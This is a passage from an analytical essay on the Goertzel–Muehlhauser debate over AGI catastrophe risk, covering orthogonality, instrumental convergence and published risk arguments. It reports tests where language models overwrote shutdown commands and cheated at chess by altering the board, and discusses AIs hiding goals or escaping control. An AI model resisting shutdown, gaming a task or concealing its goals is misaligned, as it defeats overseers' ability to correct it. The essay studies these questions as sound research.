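Goertzel did object to the paper's brief treatment of his "AI Nanny", a somewhat smarter-than-human AI that would watch over humanity and stop AGI or other technologies from going wrong. Muehlhauser and Salamon had suggested that its builders would probably first have to solve the hard problem of keeping an AI's goals the same while it radically rewrites itself. Goertzel thought engineers could make a Nanny well above human intelligence without designing it to rewrite itself at all. Muehlhauser expected an advanced AI to want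 to improve itself anyway, because a more capable AI is better at achieving its goals.

A LessWrong commenter supported Goertzel by noting that people can set the strength of a chess program. He wrote that an AI will not care about becoming as intelligent as possible unless somebody makes it care. But a chess program cannot reason about its own code, whereas a machine able to police the world's AI laboratories would presumably understand AI design very well. Its builders would therefore need some reason to expect that it would not modify itself.

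Goertzel also took offence at a sentence about "those of us working on AI safety theory", which seemed to exclude him. He had designed GOLEM, a self-modifying AI that might keep its original goals through repeated changes, and considered it closer to a Friendly AI than anything the institute had published. Muehlhauser agreed that GOLEM and the Nanny AI were both safety ideas, promised to clarify the sentence, and said the Nanny AI deserved several papers of its own.

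GOLEM would need far too much computing power for anyone to build it in the near future. At best, it suggests that stable goals are possible in principle. It gives no assurance about OpenCog, the practical system the commenters feared.

### A reader's four-step argument

One reader commented on the dialogue that it was strange for people to call the argument unwritten, and laid it out in four steps. Goertzel had already expressed doubts about each step, in the post or in his letters.

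| The reader's step | Goertzel's doubt |
|---|---|
| 1. A hard takeoff quickly gives the AI godlike power. | This is possible, but nobody knows the odds. It is very unlikely before an AGI has plainly matched a highly intelligent human, and progress to that point will be fairly gradual. |
| 2. During the takeoff the AI's goals become fixed for ever. | A real AI may drift away from some goals. |
| 3. Unless those goals cover everything people value and are exactly right, the results are horrible. | Human values are robust. They already take several forms and have changed over time. |
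| 4. An AI will not arrive at human values by itself, so someone must program them in precisely. | An AGI can learn values by living among people, and greater intelligence may bring a sense of connection with other minds. |

The reader thought only the takeoff was really speculative. He defended the second step by arguing that an AI with vague, changeable goals would see the advantage of a successor with precise, fixed goals and would build one. Another commenter replied that the last three steps had no impressive technical support either.

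The reader also explained that to reject the demand for exact goals, Goertzel would have to believe either that roughly correct goals develop into human values before they become fixed, or that the range of acceptable goals is wide enough to include imprecise ones. Goertzel's remarks contain a little of both ideas. The reader called them articles of faith but had not shown that the range of acceptable goals was narrow.

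If each of the four steps has a probability of 0.8, given that the steps before it are true, the probability that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If each step has a probability of 0.95, the total is about 0.81. For the total to reach 0.95, each step needs a probability of about 0.987, which is roughly a one in eighty chance of being wrong.

These totals apply only to this route to disaster. An AI could also cause a catastrophe after a slow takeoff, so the overall risk might be higher. Still, someone who thinks each of the four steps is merely likely has no basis in this argument for being nearly certain of catastrophe.

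### Attempts to write the argument down

Two weeks after the first dialogue appeared, Kaj Sotala, who worked for the institute, posted a draft called *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* (2012). He called Goertzel's complaint valid and responded to Goertzel's actual plan. He argued that even an AGI with friendly-looking goals, a human-like design and a caring upbringing would have a very large chance of turning out unfriendly.

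Sotala assumed that the AGI would at some point escape human control. People would then depend on its goals, which are made of concepts. If its builders taught it what "consent" means with thousands of examples in which the person always says yes, the AGI might learn that consent means saying yes, and later frighten people into saying it. Sotala argued that people cannot fully define their own concepts, that an AGI without a human brain's built-in tendencies would probably learn different ones, and that nobody could reliably check whether they matched. A powerful AGI might then exploit any difference, with catastrophic results.

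One commenter asked why a superhuman AGI would fail to work out what its makers meant by "make people happy". Sotala replied that the programming is the AGI itself, not an instruction that the AGI reads and then interprets. Similarly, people still feel hungry after learning why evolution gave them hunger. This explains why understanding people's wishes is not enough to make an AI share them, but it does not show that builders would fail to make it share them.

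Another commenter, a programmer, criticized intuitions about random minds. He argued that most random programs crash or run in simple loops, so minds that work and can improve themselves are already a very unusual selection. To show how easy it is to produce such reasoning, he then invented an opposite argument, in which the simplest goals that prevent an AI from harming itself also lead it to protect other life. A reader with a background in computer science complained that Sotala had numbered his paragraphs without defining "AGI". Sotala wrote that the institute had kept him busy with other paid work and that he would return to the draft eventually.

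The argument's most doubtful premise is that any difference in concepts would probably be catastrophic. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, an error that gives nobody reason to fear it. Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that defenders must show that an AI's errors would be large enough for it to accept permanently disempowering humanity to gain power. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it because he also cares about other people and the law. He concludes that the leading arguments do not establish that an AI's errors would be that large.

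Muehlhauser had told Goertzel to look forward to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In it, Bostrom made a long philosophical case for the worry, based on the claims that a very intelligent agent could have almost any final goal and that most such goals would give it a reason to acquire resources. He hedged his conclusion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as writing that the outcome "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct", and lists Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk as over 95%. Goertzel had named Bostrom in 2010 as one of the thinkers who did not accept the Scary Idea, and the quoted sentence is consistent with that.

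Writing on Econlib in 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan raised a similar objection to Yudkowsky's short version of the argument. Caplan thought that AIs being "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no species is automatically nice. He suggested the premise should instead be that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that plausible, but only because many governments would build such AIs on purpose.

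The clearest version with separate premises came from Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he divided the worry into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
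| They have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

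The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The Scary Idea concerns what happens if someone succeeds in building an AGI, so a fairer comparison leaves out the first two claims. The other four give about 10% on his original figures, which is alarming but far from almost certain. The research project AI Impacts also sets out the premises one by one in *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*. It gives the conclusion only a "non-negligible probability" and adds that the argument's success depends on quantities such as how far an AI's goals differ from people's.

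### The 2025 versions

MIRI finally published its own case for near-certain catastrophe, *The Problem*, on its website in February 2025. *The Problem* put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments did not intervene soon and aggressively. It argued that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that superhuman AI will pursue goals persistently, that those goals will very probably be wrong, and that an AI with the wrong goals would have the motive and the ability to destroy humanity.

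They also gave a reason why builders have so little control over an AI's goals. Engineers train a modern AI by repeatedly adjusting a large network until it behaves well, rather than writing goals into its code, and they cannot see what goals it has learned. MIRI compared this process with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste once led people to good food but now leads them to junk food. An AI might likewise learn a goal that matches its makers' wishes in training but departs from them once it has more power.

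This fills the gap in Salamon's argument by explaining how people who try to build a friendly mind could still get an unfriendly one. But MIRI also used reasoning close to her original argument when it wrote that most possible goals would be very bad for people, and compared them to lottery tickets, most of which lose. Goertzel's old reply still applies, because we can conclude little from the number of losing tickets until we know how strongly training favours the winners.

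Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They predicted disaster if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website). They made the case about goals in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". They also argued that engineers would get only one try, because people can test safety methods only on an AI too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work the first time on one strong enough to do so.

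Goertzel replied within weeks of the book's publication that September. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, he granted that nobody can rule out AGI causing extinction, but repeated his 2010 complaint that Yudkowsky had jumped from "might" to "almost certainly". He wrote that people would create "mind children" that started with some version of human values, rather than draw minds at random. He took the fact that training can influence language models as a hint that AIs can learn values. He also argued that an AGI would be less likely to have narrow, destructive goals if thousands or millions of different people helped develop and govern it.

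Goertzel's point about random minds misses most of the book's case, which is about how training goes wrong. His point about language models is relevant to that case, but Yudkowsky and Soares answer such evidence by saying that an AI's friendly talk reveals little, because its makers trained it to talk that way. One commenter also corrected Goertzel for writing that they consider beneficial AGI impossible, when their prediction is about current techniques. This matters because Goertzel says he is building his new system, Hyperon, very differently from language models. If it is different enough, the book's main claim does not cover it. The commenters of 2010, by contrast, had condemned every AGI without a proof of Friendliness.

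The most detailed criticism of the training argument came from three founders of the AI company Mechanize, who, like Goertzel, were answering people who said their work would destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) called the book the nearest thing to a standard case for doom, but said it did not lay out its premises cleanly. They argued that evolution is a poor comparison for training because evolution can change only genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They thought training was more like a person's upbringing, since someone raised to believe that lending at interest is immoral usually comes to believe it.

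Barnett and colleagues also rejected the argument that friendly behaviour is weak evidence. By that reasoning, they wrote, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. The comparison is not quite fair, because people know much more about what other humans want than about what goes on inside an AI. Their criticism of the "one try" argument is stronger. AIs will probably spend a long period able to resist some kinds of control but unable to take over the world, and engineers can find and correct mistakes during that time. That would not help if an AI hid its goals until it was strong enough to win, as MIRI expects a dangerous one to do.

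Other reviewers were split in the same way. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* complains that the book offers thought experiments and unexamined premises instead of extraordinary evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was less dismissive in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, placing the truth somewhere between the views of the book's admirers and its mockers.

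### Whether Goertzel got his argument

The written argument Goertzel asked for in 2012 now exists in more than one form, and readers can identify its steps and dispute them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the book's argument as a hard test case for a method of showing that decision-makers understand the reasoning behind a decision. The paper reports that the method can be applied to the argument, but this does not make the argument more likely to be right.

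Goertzel has still not been given a rigorous argument that catastrophe is nearly certain. Carlsmith assigned a probability to every premise and reached a modest total. MIRI gave a total above 90% without showing how confident one should be in each step, and the steps about training and about having only one chance to get things right remain in serious dispute. MIRI has attempted the second of Goertzel's three options, a rigorous argument, but the third still better describes its final figure, which is a judgement by people who have studied the problem for a long time. A reader can follow the published reasoning without having to share that judgement.

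That helps Goertzel's case less than it may seem, because he set a high bar for stopping his work. He told Muehlhauser that he would stop if someone gave him a rational argument that it would "most probably" destroy humanity. Most passengers would refuse to board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, and they would expect the manufacturer to show that it was safe. Goertzel has not given a comparable argument that his own approach is safe. In 2025 he wrote that nothing can guarantee a good outcome, but that his way of building and raising AGI makes one more likely.

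## Goertzel on whether a superintelligence would keep a pointless goal

Goertzel doubted that a vastly superhuman machine would devote itself to a pointless goal, such as turning everything into pictures of a cartoon mouse. Muehlhauser saw no reason why it would abandon such a goal. If he was right, one careless choice of goal could be fatal, because the machine would not reconsider it. They argued about the cartoon mouse in the first dialogue and about the general theory in the second.

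### The Mickey Mouse goal

In his first letter, Goertzel defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments" and noted that this makes the content of the goal irrelevant. Under this definition, a machine that reshaped every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would be highly intelligent. Goertzel found the definition useful in his AGI work. But he also felt that the Mickey Mouse goal was stupid because it was "somehow out of harmony with the Cosmos", and he wanted a concept of intelligence that could account for that feeling.

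Muehlhauser replied that he didn't know what harmony with the Cosmos meant. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", roughly the ability to get what one wants in many kinds of situation using few resources. The machine is not stupid by either definition. He argued that its goal is stupid only when judged by Goertzel's own goals. He then asked, without using the disputed word, whether a machine that was far better than people at achieving goals, and wanted Mickey Mouse shapes above all, would decide to want something else.

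In March Goertzel offered what he called a rough first attempt at a definition, in which a goal is stupid if a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with it when free to interact with the world and to revise its top-level goals in light of experience. This is clearer than harmony with the Cosmos, but it doesn't single out pointless goals. Such a system is unlikely to end up with any very specific goal, including preserving the works of Bach.

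The definition also covers only systems that are free to revise their final goals, whereas Muehlhauser had asked about a machine that already has a final goal. An agent that wants Mickey Mouse shapes seems to have a reason to avoid wanting anything else. However, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Even if a real machine drifts away from its explicit goals, as Goertzel expected, its new goals might also be pointless.

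Goertzel admitted he had no rigorous argument for his intuition. He added that the institute had no rigorous argument that such a machine was possible either, even though it paid people to write and philosophise full-time. Muehlhauser dropped the example the next day and left readers to draw their own conclusions.

### Possible goals and likely goals

Muehlhauser returned to the subject a month later in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), asking Goertzel which parts of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) failed to persuade him. The paper defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry. If intelligence is one axis of a graph and final goals are the other, nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent.

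Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He illustrates this with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit called this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be a superb planner. Similarly, he says that even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, an agent could plan superbly without that understanding. Goertzel could therefore be right that some goals are stupid, in a sense closer to "unwise",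 without contradicting Bostrom.

Goertzel wrote that the thesis might be true, "but who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" He proposed an interdependency thesis instead. He claimed that in practice intelligence and final goals are "highly and subtly interdependent", so different levels of intelligence correlate strongly with different probability distributions over final goals.

Both theses can be true. Suppose 100 in a thousand simple AIs have a pointless final goal, but only one in a thousand superintelligences does. Bostrom would be right that such a superintelligence is possible, and Goertzel would be right that the share of AIs with pointless goals changes with intelligence. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence some particular goal might be hard in practice.

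The interdependency thesis is not reassuring by itself, because it leaves open which goals go with high intelligence. If the people who pay for the most capable AIs want them to win wars, greater intelligence would go with more dangerous goals. Goertzel needed the narrower claim that very intelligent systems tend to have less foolish goals, and he argued for it with one of Bostrom's examples. Bostrom had written that a superintelligence that values only the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. Goertzel complained that Bostrom gave no evidence. The criticism is fair, because Bostrom's claim is about engineering rather than possibility. A programmer can state the pi goal, unlike human welfare, in a line of code, but a goal that is easy to state may still be hard to instil in a machine that acquires its goals by learning.

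Goertzel then suggested that calculating pi doesn't require superintelligence, so a superintelligence with that goal would probably have it "subverted" once it was connected to the real world. A LessWrong reader answered that people already spend their lives on pi, inventing algorithms, proving theorems and building special supercomputers. This shows that the goal would give a superintelligence difficult work to do, but not that a very intelligent mind could care about nothing else, since the people who love pi also care about other things, such as their families.

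Two later works address practice more directly. *Arguing orthogonality published form* defends a narrower thesis in three steps. It argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist in the physical universe, that people who can build a human-level AI can give it any of an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence people could build, directly or indirectly. This brings Bostrom's claim closer to engineering, but it doesn't establish which of these systems people are likely to build.

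*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes a position close to Goertzel's. It calls scenarios about AIs that turn the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic, because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The two developed together in living things, since what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive. This is a good reason to expect intelligence and goals to be connected in evolved creatures, but engineers do not have to repeat evolution. Even where intelligence and values are connected, the values need not be kind, as in a spider, whose abilities also fit its needs.

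### From useful means to likely behaviour

Even a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi could be dangerous, because it could use any amount of matter and energy as computing equipment. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro generalised this worry in 2008, arguing that advanced AIs would tend to have "basic drives" to survive, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. By a drive he meant a tendency that an AI will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. His paper appeared in a conference volume that Wang and Goertzel co-edited.

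Goertzel thought Omohundro's argument relied on evolution. He said it might hold if many distinct AIs competed for resources, but not if AGI took the form of what he called a "mindplex", a network of minds that are less separate than human minds. Muehlhauser agreed that the future was unlikely to consist of such a competition, but said the argument didn't need one and that he preferred Bostrom's version.

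Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He notes that people feel no urge to fill in their tax returns, but most do it because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with many other things they want. Likewise, a machine with a goal that lies in the future has a reason to survive, even if it places no value on its own life, because it can do more to achieve the goal if it still exists.

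In his instrumental convergence thesis, he claims that certain means would improve an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means.

Goertzel accepted that the means are useful but rejected the inference that agents will pursue them. He thought it might follow if something like natural selection produced the agents, but not if engineers designed them carefully. He also called the phrase "wide range" somewhat weaselly. If Bostrom had written "nearly all feasible" goals, Goertzel would have denied that such means exist, but he would have been readier to accept the inference. Bostrom's wording is indeed loose, since he introduces the thesis by describing objectives that help with "almost any final goal" but uses only the weaker "wide range" in the thesis itself.

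Suppose there are 1,000 conceivable goals, and that gathering enormous computing power helps with 900 of them. If engineers picked a goal at random, there would be a 90% chance that their machine had a use for the computing power. The chance would be zero if they picked only from the other 100, even though computing power would still help with 90% of conceivable goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives an example of such a goal in *Instrumental Divergence*. A machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because that would delay the milk.

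The same arithmetic can work against Goertzel. A means that helps with only 100 of the 1,000 goals will be useful to every machine if engineers choose only from those 100. Companies want AIs that make money and do research, and more computing power helps with both. So the number of conceivable goals a means helps with matters much less than which goals engineers will try to give their machines and whether the machines will end up with them.

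Muehlhauser answered on 19 April that an intelligent system works out plans likely to achieve its final goals, rather than just following fixed rules for fixed situations, and so it will find the means that Bostrom describes. He added that rules against using those means would fail, because a superhuman AGI would realise that it could achieve more without the rules and would invent a way around them.

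This explains how a machine would discover a useful means, but the machine will use it only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Gallow notes that being a billionaire would help with many of his goals, yet he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people reply that acquiring resources would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is already assuming something about the machine's desires. He is only partly right, because the risk of failure is also a drawback, and greater ability usually reduces that risk whatever the agent wants.

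Muehlhauser's point about rules is strong when a machine's rules conflict with its goals, because the machine then has a reason to look for ways around them. A machine whose goals included not taking power would have no reason to overcome that restraint. His argument therefore leaves engineers the option of building the restraint into the goals themselves, if they can find out how.

### Optimization power and the Riemann hypothesis

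In the same letter Muehlhauser suggested that the word "intelligence" was getting in the way, and proposed to talk instead about "optimization power", roughly an agent's ability to arrange the world according to its preferences, across a very broad range of possible preferences and environments. He expected that within a century or two machines would have far more of this power than people. He wrote that such a machine would "almost certainly" optimise the world for something other than what people want, because human wants are complex and fragile and people are still confused about them. A superhuman machine with the final goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis would simply be very good at solving it, "by whatever means necessary".

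The new term, "optimization power", removes the ambiguity about stupid goals, because a machine with a silly goal can still have it. But the term does not support the words "almost certainly", because a machine's power does not indicate what its goal will be. Muehlhauser's evidence that the goal would be bad was the complexity of human values, which makes it easy to get them wrong but does not show how wrong engineers will get them.

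Goertzel objected to calling a superhuman mind an optimization power. He compared this to a dog calling a human an "eating and mating power". People do eat and mate, but a dog that knew only this would understand little of what they do. He was not confident that anyone could usefully describe a superhuman AGI as optimising anything. Tarsney (2025) shares some of this caution in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He assumes for the sake of the mathematics that an agent maximises expected utility, but is sceptical of the argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must behave that way.

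The dog comparison has a weakness, because a partial description can still cover what matters to the observer. A cow understands almost nothing about a farmer's life, but the farmer's eating habits are the part that concerns the cow most. If a superhuman machine had thousands of interests that people could not understand, and one of them required all the Earth's energy, people would still be in danger.

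An AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic had released a proof found with the company's model, Claude. This does not test Muehlhauser's claim, which concerned a machine that wanted a solution above everything else and was vastly more able than people to get it. Claude is a general assistant that worked on the problem because a mathematician gave it the task and guided its approach. Its success shows that an AI can help to solve the problem without seizing the world's computers, but not what a machine would do if nothing else mattered to it.

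### How the exchange ended

Muehlhauser ended the debate on 1 May. He wrote that it had reached "the point of diminishing marginal returns", told readers to judge Bostrom's paper for themselves, and cited Omohundro for the claim that advanced systems tend to become optimisers. He did not answer Goertzel's objection to the phrase "wide range", and Goertzel had not returned to Muehlhauser's question of why a machine would abandon a goal it has reason to protect.

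Goertzel ended the dialogue by describing the whole argument as one between intuitions. He wrote that people at the institute felt strongly that AGI would kill everyone and that intelligent agents would share certain goals, but that by reasoning they could support only the weaker claims that AGI might plausibly kill everyone and that some goals are useful to a wide range of agents. He also felt strongly that a well-raised OpenCog would become benevolent, but could fully argue only that this was plausible. "In my case just like yours," he wrote, "reason is far weaker than intuition." He added that an intuition may be enough to start a project but not to stop someone else's. He praised the institute for raising difficult questions and hoped to continue the discussion one day with a human-level AGI as mediator.

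This described the letters fairly but made the matter sound more hopeless than it was. Whether Bostrom's usefulness claim implies anything about behaviour is a question of logic, and philosophers have since made progress on it.

### What an agent with random goals would do

One way to make "wide range" precise is to suppose that an agent's goals are chosen at random and ask what the agent would probably do. This assumption favours the institute because it removes the influence of the careful engineers Goertzel relied on.

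Alexander Turner and colleagues published a well-known result of this kind in 2021. In a simplified version, a machine can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is being switched off. It gives each state a different score and chooses the highest. Across all the ways of assigning those scores to the states, being switched off scores highest in only a quarter, so most sets of preferences favour staying on. Turner and colleagues proved a general version for agents that collect rewards over time, and conjectured that such agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

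Thorstad answers by supposing that engineers replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the machine harmlessly counts sheep and which it can never leave. If there are 97 such states and three others, a sheep-counting state ranks first in 97 of every 100 shuffles. By the same reasoning, most machines would choose to count sheep, and engineers would have an easy solution. A defender of the original argument might say that a sensible machine would value all the sheep-counting states alike because they are so similar. But then the number of states reveals little about what a machine will prefer, and the original argument also loses its force.

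Thorstad's other objection is that nobody acquires values by shuffling. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A shuffle could swap the two numbers, but that doesn't mean he could easily have grown up with them swapped. The objection is a more precise version of Goertzel's reply that nobody is building a random mind. It depends on training being a fairly reliable way to instil values. As part of his evidence for that, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would act.

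Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are drawn at random, and still finds less instrumental convergence than Bostrom expected. A rational agent with random desires is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to Bostrom. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of results. If one option allows every result that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set of results extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger. Survival is usually such an option, because a machine that survives can still do nothing, which would leave the world much as its destruction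 would have. Tarsney concedes that this is an idealisation, since most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others.

Such trade-offs limit what anyone can predict. Suppose a machine faces four possible outcomes and must choose between two kinds of influence. A veto rules out one outcome and leaves each of the other three with a one in three chance. A boost raises one outcome's chance to one in two and leaves each of the others with one in six.

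| The machine's preferences | Chance of a good outcome with the veto | Chance of a good outcome with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are good and one is bad | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is good and three are bad | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A machine that is easy to please prefers the veto, while one that is hard to please prefers the boost. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no ranking of all situations by power can predict which situation an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. Predicting that requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

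The prediction becomes much firmer if a machine has a good chance of near-total power. The ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever one wants, unless gaining it requires a large sacrifice or the future already looks very good. In a world of many strong rivals, where even the most powerful cannot hope for such control, convergence may have little predictive value. The strength of Bostrom's inference therefore depends partly on a hard takeoff, which Goertzel also doubted. Tarsney does not argue that real AIs will have random goals, but notes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

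### Tests on language models

Researchers can now look for such behaviour in real systems. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a test in which models received an instruction to shut down partway through a series of maths problems. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. In another test, AI agents faced a strong chess program and sometimes cheated by changing the position on the board, particularly if the experimenters had warned them that honest play would not beat it.

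In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) attributes such behaviour to systems pursuing goals when they have tools and understand their situation, not to a survival instinct. This is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, since a model that is switched off cannot finish its maths problems. The findings also weaken Goertzel's assumption of careful engineering, because the models disobeyed plain instructions. But experimenters designed these situations to provoke such behaviour, so the results do not show how common it is in ordinary use. Working on a maths problem for a few more minutes is also far less extreme than taking over the world to solve it.

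Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, measured how the tendency changes during training. They tested copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model, saved at 16 points in its training. Its developers had trained it first to imitate example answers, then to favour the better of two answers, and finally by reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. The researchers gave each copy the same 76 tasks, on subjects such as evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. A second AI, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental reasoning, and scores of 0.5 or more counted as positive.

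| Point in training | Positive answers out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

The rate nearly doubled and then fell to less than half its starting level. The rate for a larger model in the same family also ended lower, at 22.4% compared with 35.5% at the start. If any training towards a goal steadily strengthened instrumental behaviour, the rate should have kept rising.

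The exact figures are uncertain. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on about 69% of answers on average, and on only 55% at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, or word fragments, so a model that had learned to reason at length might have hit the limit before it reached a plan. A positive score means the model wrote instrumental reasoning in response to a prompt, not that it had a goal of its own or would act on one.

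The experiment gives Goertzel some support, because the same model behaved very differently at different stages of training. It gives less support to his trust in careful design, because the last stage rewarded correct answers and the fall in instrumental reasoning was probably a side effect. The earlier rise may have been a side effect too.

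## Wang on what counts as an artificial general intelligence

Wang thought Muehlhauser was worried about a kind of machine nobody would ever build. Goertzel had objected that an ideal of reasoning for minds with unlimited computing power is a poor guide for limited ones. Wang went further and made such limits part of his definition of intelligence, so a machine without them did not count as intelligent. Muehlhauser replied that his arguments covered Wang's machines too.

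### Insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang told Muehlhauser that by AGI he meant computer systems that follow "roughly the same principles as the human mind". He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's surroundings under a restriction he calls the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR). His paper "What Do You Mean by 'AI'?" (2008), to which he referred Muehlhauser, compares five typical ways to define the field. Wang defines AI by a principle rather than by human-like behaviour or skill at particular tasks, so he expected an AGI with a different body and experience to behave unlike a person.

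In *A New Approach Toward AI*, a chapter of his 2006 book, Wang explains that the restriction means the system's hardware has a fixed capacity, every task has a time limit, and the system's experience can have any content that its input language can express.

Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives everyday examples. When a disk is full, the user has to decide what to delete, whereas an intelligent system would make space on its own. An ordinary algorithm that needs three seconds produces nothing after two, and doesn't improve its answer if given seven. A system that works in real time would have a rough answer after two seconds and perhaps a better one after seven. An open system also has to accept information that contradicts its beliefs, and tasks that nobody prepared it for.

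A system can have limits without satisfying AIKR. A pocket calculator, for example, has very little memory, but it has enough for every sum it accepts, and it shows an error for the rest. Wang thinks most AI programs are like this. Once programmers have a complete algorithm for a problem and a computer that can run it, he says, solving the problem takes computation but no intelligence. He therefore thinks it fair that people stop calling a problem an AI problem once somebody has solved it.

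*The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011), the other paper Wang recommended to Muehlhauser, treats intelligence as a form of rationality. A system is rational if it does its best with what it knows and the time it has. A doctor who chooses the best treatment she can think of in one minute is rational in this sense, even if she would have found a better one after an hour in a library. The paper argues that traditional models of rationality all assume sufficient knowledge or resources in some form, and that minor revisions to the models cannot remove this assumption.

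Wang's own system, NARS, illustrates his alternative. According to *A Logical Model of Intelligence* (Wang, 2025), NARS can receive a new fact, question or goal at any moment. At each step it selects a concept, a task and a belief according to their current priorities, draws a conclusion, and adjusts the priorities. Many tasks compete for its time, and it may change an answer when it gets more evidence or time.

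NARS attaches two numbers to each belief, a frequency and a confidence. If three of four observed swans were white, the frequency of "swans are white" is 3/4. The confidence, on the usual setting, is the number of observations divided by that number plus one, which is 4/5. After a hundred swans, 75 of them white, the frequency is still 3/4 but the confidence is about 0.99. The confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can change any belief.

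### Why AIXI qualifies on one definition only

Muehlhauser and Salamon defined intelligence as an agent's ability to use resources efficiently to optimise the world according to its preferences. Under their definition, an AGI matches or exceeds people at this in virtually all domains of interest. Wang's definition concerns how a system works rather than how much it can do.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a mathematical version of the first kind of definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They score an agent π as follows:

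Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, so success in simple environments counts most. AIXI gets the highest possible score almost by construction, because it chooses actions to maximise expected reward under the same kind of weighting. The formula has no term for time or memory, so an agent that thinks for a billion years before each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves immediately.

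AIXI fails Wang's test for the same reason. It learns about an initially unknown environment, but its processing is unlimited, so it never has to select what to ignore or when to stop computing.

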